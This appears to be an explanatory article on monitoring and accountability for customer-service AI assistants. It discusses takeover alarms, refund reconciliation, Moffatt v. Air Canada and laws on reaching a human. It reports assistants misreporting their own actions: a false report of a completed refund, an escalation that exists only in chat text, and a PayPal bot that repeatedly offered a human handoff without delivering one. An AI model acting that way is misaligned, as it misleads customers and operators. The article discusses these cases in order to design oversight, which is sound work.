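To catch the patient thief, the shop needs an alarm triggered by something other than volume. Notices sent to the old address let owners report changes they didn't request, and two such complaints should be enough to suspend the tool. The assistant has to pass these complaints on at once, because they are the shop's best alarm and would wait in a queue if it treated them as ordinary login problems.

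To catch silent failures, software can run a different comparison each night, matching the day's refunds against orders and returns and listing any payment to a customer who returned nothing. This would expose the misdirected $80 within a day, even though the assistant and the payment system had both recorded a success. It won't catch a wrong amount refunded for a real return unless the software also recalculates the amount.

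Alarms can also fail without anyone noticing, as Anthropic's incomplete scan of its transcripts did. To catch such failures, an operator can create a harmless test event each day, such as a forbidden reset on a dummy account, and treat a missing alarm as a fault. Logs also create a privacy risk for customers because they collect addresses, complaints and payment details in one place. The shop should limit access to the logs and delete them once the time for disputes has passed.

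### Who is responsible when the assistant is wrong?

Quoting a policy is in the first row of the table because it needs no proof of identity. A wrong quotation can still cost the company money. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page that ruled out such reductions after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for a total of C$1,630.36 and applied within days. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused the refund, pointing to the link.

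Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. The link to the correct page did not change the outcome, because Air Canada could not explain why customers should trust one part of its site more than another, or why they should have to check one against the other. Rivers ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, for a total of C$812.02 with interest and fees.

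The decision has limits. It came from a tribunal, not a court, as Business Law Today notes. Air Canada never described how its chatbot worked, so it may not have been a language model. The airline also relied on its contract terms without producing them, and a better-prepared company might fare differently. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which concerns whether a company took reasonable care to make its statements accurate, so the case doesn't settle who pays when an assistant lets a thief into an account.

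Still, the reasoning doesn't depend on the technology, and it gives operators a reason to check even harmless-looking answers. The shop can have its assistant answer policy questions only from the current policy page, and have software compare any deadline or amount in the reply with that page. Air Canada's chatbot would have failed this check. The check will miss a correct quotation applied to the wrong situation, and some customers will get a stiffer answer than they hoped for.

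### Reaching a person who can help

Software outside the assistant should handle escalations to a person. It should open the case, give the customer its number and raise an alarm if nobody picks it up. An escalation that exists only in the assistant's text is no better than a false report of a completed refund. Moffatt got a reply from an employee, but *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* describes a customer who had trouble reaching one. Amy Pollick contacted PayPal after hackers took the $125 in her account. An AI assistant told her that it couldn't process her request and offered to connect her to a person. When she typed "Yes", it repeated the offer, and this happened four times.

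Most customers still have no general legal right to speak to a person. California has gone further than most places. Since 1 January 2026, its Assembly Bill 578 has required food delivery platforms to provide a human representative when automation can't resolve a problem, according to Contact Center Pipeline's *Automation, Refunds, and Rights to a Human*. The state's companion chatbot law, SB 243, is also in force, but the National Law Review notes that it exempts customer service bots.

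A broader Californian law, *AB 1609* (CalMatters, 2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. When a customer asks for a person during business hours, the business must make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes, or offer an appointment within one business day. It may not present a chatbot as human. Penalties are up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, but only public prosecutors can sue. The law doesn't cover services with a free option, so it would probably not have helped the owners of stolen Instagram accounts.

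Both sides in the debate had obvious interests. A union of communications workers sponsored the bill, according to *Zbur Bill Guaranteeing Access to Human Customer Service Passes Assembly* (Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, 2026). A business coalition led by CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, objected to the cost and called timing rules "ill-suited to the realities of customer service". The final version partly accommodates that objection by counting commercially reasonable measures designed to comply as a good-faith effort.

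In the European Union, a chatbot can't be a trader's only contact channel, but Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series* explains that consumers dealing with a chatbot have no general right to demand a human. On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act with nearly twenty new obligations for online business. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the proposal isn't binding yet because the European Parliament and the Council still have to take positions on it.

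A right to speak to a person does little to help customers if that person can only repeat what the assistant said. During the Californian debate, CalChamber (2026) asked lawmakers to clarify whether any live representative would satisfy the 15-minute rule or only one able to resolve the issue. The enacted definition requires a natural person who provides customer service or support, and doesn't mention whether that person must be able to resolve the issue. A company could apparently comply by connecting the owner of a stolen account to someone who sees the thief's address on the record and turns the owner away.

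To help her, the person needs the account's history from before the theft, other ways to verify her (such as past payments or an identity document), and the authority to restore the old address. A thief with a convincing story could exploit the same powers, so the shop should require a second employee's approval before any restoration, freeze the account while they decide, and log the result like any other change.
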